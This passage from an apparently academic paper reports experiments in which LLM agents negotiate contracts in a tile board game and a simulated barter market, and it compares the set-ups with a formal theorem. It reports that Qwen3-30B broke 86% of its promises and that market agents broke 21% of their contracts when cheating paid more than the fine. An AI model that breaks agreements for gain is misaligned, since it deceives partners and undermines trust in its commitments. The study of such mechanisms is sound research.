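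The models seldom managed this. On asymmetric boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. About half of these contracts assigned each player the same number of tiles, although Red needed a deal much less than Blue did. Red could therefore have demanded more, as the proposer in Theorem 3.1 does, but it usually didn't.

Shared points led to more unequal terms, perhaps because a demand for points is easier to state than a route. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player received any points from the other. In one case, Red asked for 20 points, Blue offered 5, and they agreed that Blue would give 18 and receive nothing in return. On the board in the example, this would leave Red with 83 points and Blue with 57. A proposer with unlimited transfers could have taken nearly all of the 140 points.

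Red also bargained better when it knew how much Blue needed it. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points on asymmetric boards when the players could see each other's positions, chips and routes, but 5.1 when they couldn't.

Points contracts should also give players a reason to keep their promises. If a player will get 18 points when its partner finishes, it gains by giving up a chip worth 5. Yet Qwen3-30B broke 86% of its promises under these contracts. When it played itself on mutually dependent boards, it averaged 6 points without a contract, 9 with shared points and 50 with a coded contract.

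Some of the promised amounts were too small to help. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1 proposed that each player give the other 10 points for finishing. Each player needed two chips from the other, and giving up two chips meant losing exactly 10 points, so a player that had already received its chips gained nothing by giving its partner the chips for both moves. The coded contract avoids this problem by making the transfer itself automatic.

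### Contracts that agents can break

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a weaker form of enforcement. Their simulated market has 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods, and it loses 1 for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. The agents barter for 200 rounds, and either side of a trade can take the other's goods without delivering its own. The agents can always talk to one another and see their past dealings with each partner.

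In the contract condition, two agents can sign an agreement to trade, and one that fails to deliver pays the other a fine of 6. In the mediation condition, they can instead hand a trade to the program. If both do so, the program can carry out the exchange itself and neither can cheat. Ng and Shen also added agents that always cheat, in three stages. The table gives the average utility of the honest agents, summed over each block of 50 rounds:

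| Rounds | Agents that always cheat | Communication only | Contracts | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 318 | 271 | 359 |
| 51–100 | 4 | 310 | 287 | 388 |
| 101–150 | 8 | 298 | 285 | 402 |
| 151–200 | 16 | 283 | 287 | 407 |
| Total | | 1,209 | 1,130 | 1,556 |

Overall, contracts did worse than communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute this largely to the extra steps contracts add. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and left 725 unanswered. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. Agents that would have traded honestly anyway gained little from a contract and had more chances to refuse.

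However, contracts gave honest agents some protection that the totals don't show. With communication alone, honest agents' utility fell by 11% from the first block to the last as cheats joined. With contracts, it rose slightly, and by the last block it was about equal in the two conditions. Contracts might therefore be worth the trouble in a market with many cheats. But Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

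Agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21%), possibly in part because the fine was fixed. An agent that withholds three units can trade them elsewhere for goods worth 9 to it, so it profits even after paying the fine of 6. Theorem 3.1 avoids this by requiring fines as large as the most an agent could gain. Mediation is closer to the augmented game's contracts, which agents can't break.

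### How the set-ups compare with the theorem

None of these experiments reproduces the augmented game. They differ from it, and from one another, in who makes the offer and what the agents can transfer:

| | Who proposes | What triggers a transfer | What agents transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented game | One agent, once | States and actions | Reward, in any amount |
| Yocum and colleagues | Both agents, in turn | The terms, as the judge applies them | Emeralds |
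| Tewolde and colleagues | Every agent, followed by a vote | Actions | Points, on the same terms for all |
| Wyse and colleagues, tile contracts | Both agents, in turn | A move onto an agreed tile | Chips |
| Wyse and colleagues, shared points | Both agents, in turn | Reaching the goal | Up to 20 points |
| Ng and Shen | Either side of a trade | Delivery or breach | Goods, and a fine of 6 |

In the proof of Theorem 3.1, the proposer maximizes total reward because it keeps all reward beyond what the others would get by rejecting the contract. No agent can count on keeping that surplus when both sides make counteroffers or the group votes on drafts. The agents may still reach an efficient deal, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Going first still helped in CT-Bench, where Red opened every negotiation. In contracts over shared points, Red secured about 60% of the points even on boards where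 neither player had the stronger position.

The vote in CoopEval works well partly because mutual cooperation in all four dilemmas gives every player the same payoff, and more than it gets in equilibrium. Nobody needs compensation for signing, and a contract with the same terms for everyone couldn't provide it anyway. The results therefore don't show that agents can design a signing transfer for a player who would lose from the efficient plan. The asymmetric boards in CT-Bench come closer to testing this, and both players gained on at most 10% of them in the main version. The figure reached 26% with shared points when players could also swap chips on the spot.

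Observation is a smaller problem in these experiments. The programs can check actions, positions and deliveries, and none of the games hides effort as Huang and colleagues' games do. Natural language introduces a different uncertainty, because the judge may see exactly what happened and still misread the agents' agreement.

Transfers vary more. The prompts define a point as worth the same to every agent. A chip is worth 5 to any player that finishes, but having it can determine whether a player finishes, so moving a chip can raise the total score, unlike a transfer of reward. Agents in the market have no currency, so an agent can compensate a partner in advance only if it has goods the partner wants. Tewolde and colleagues point out that outside such games, an item can be worth more to its owner than to anyone who receives it, in which case transferring it loses some of that value.

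Backward reasoning remains the largest gap between the theory and these agents. Many of the models could design a fine for a two-action game and see that it made cooperation the best choice, but on the board they signed contracts that covered too few tiles and then failed to make up the difference. A designer can help by having a program test each draft before anyone signs it. On a 4 by 4 board, the program could search all the routes and show both players what each would score with and without the contract.
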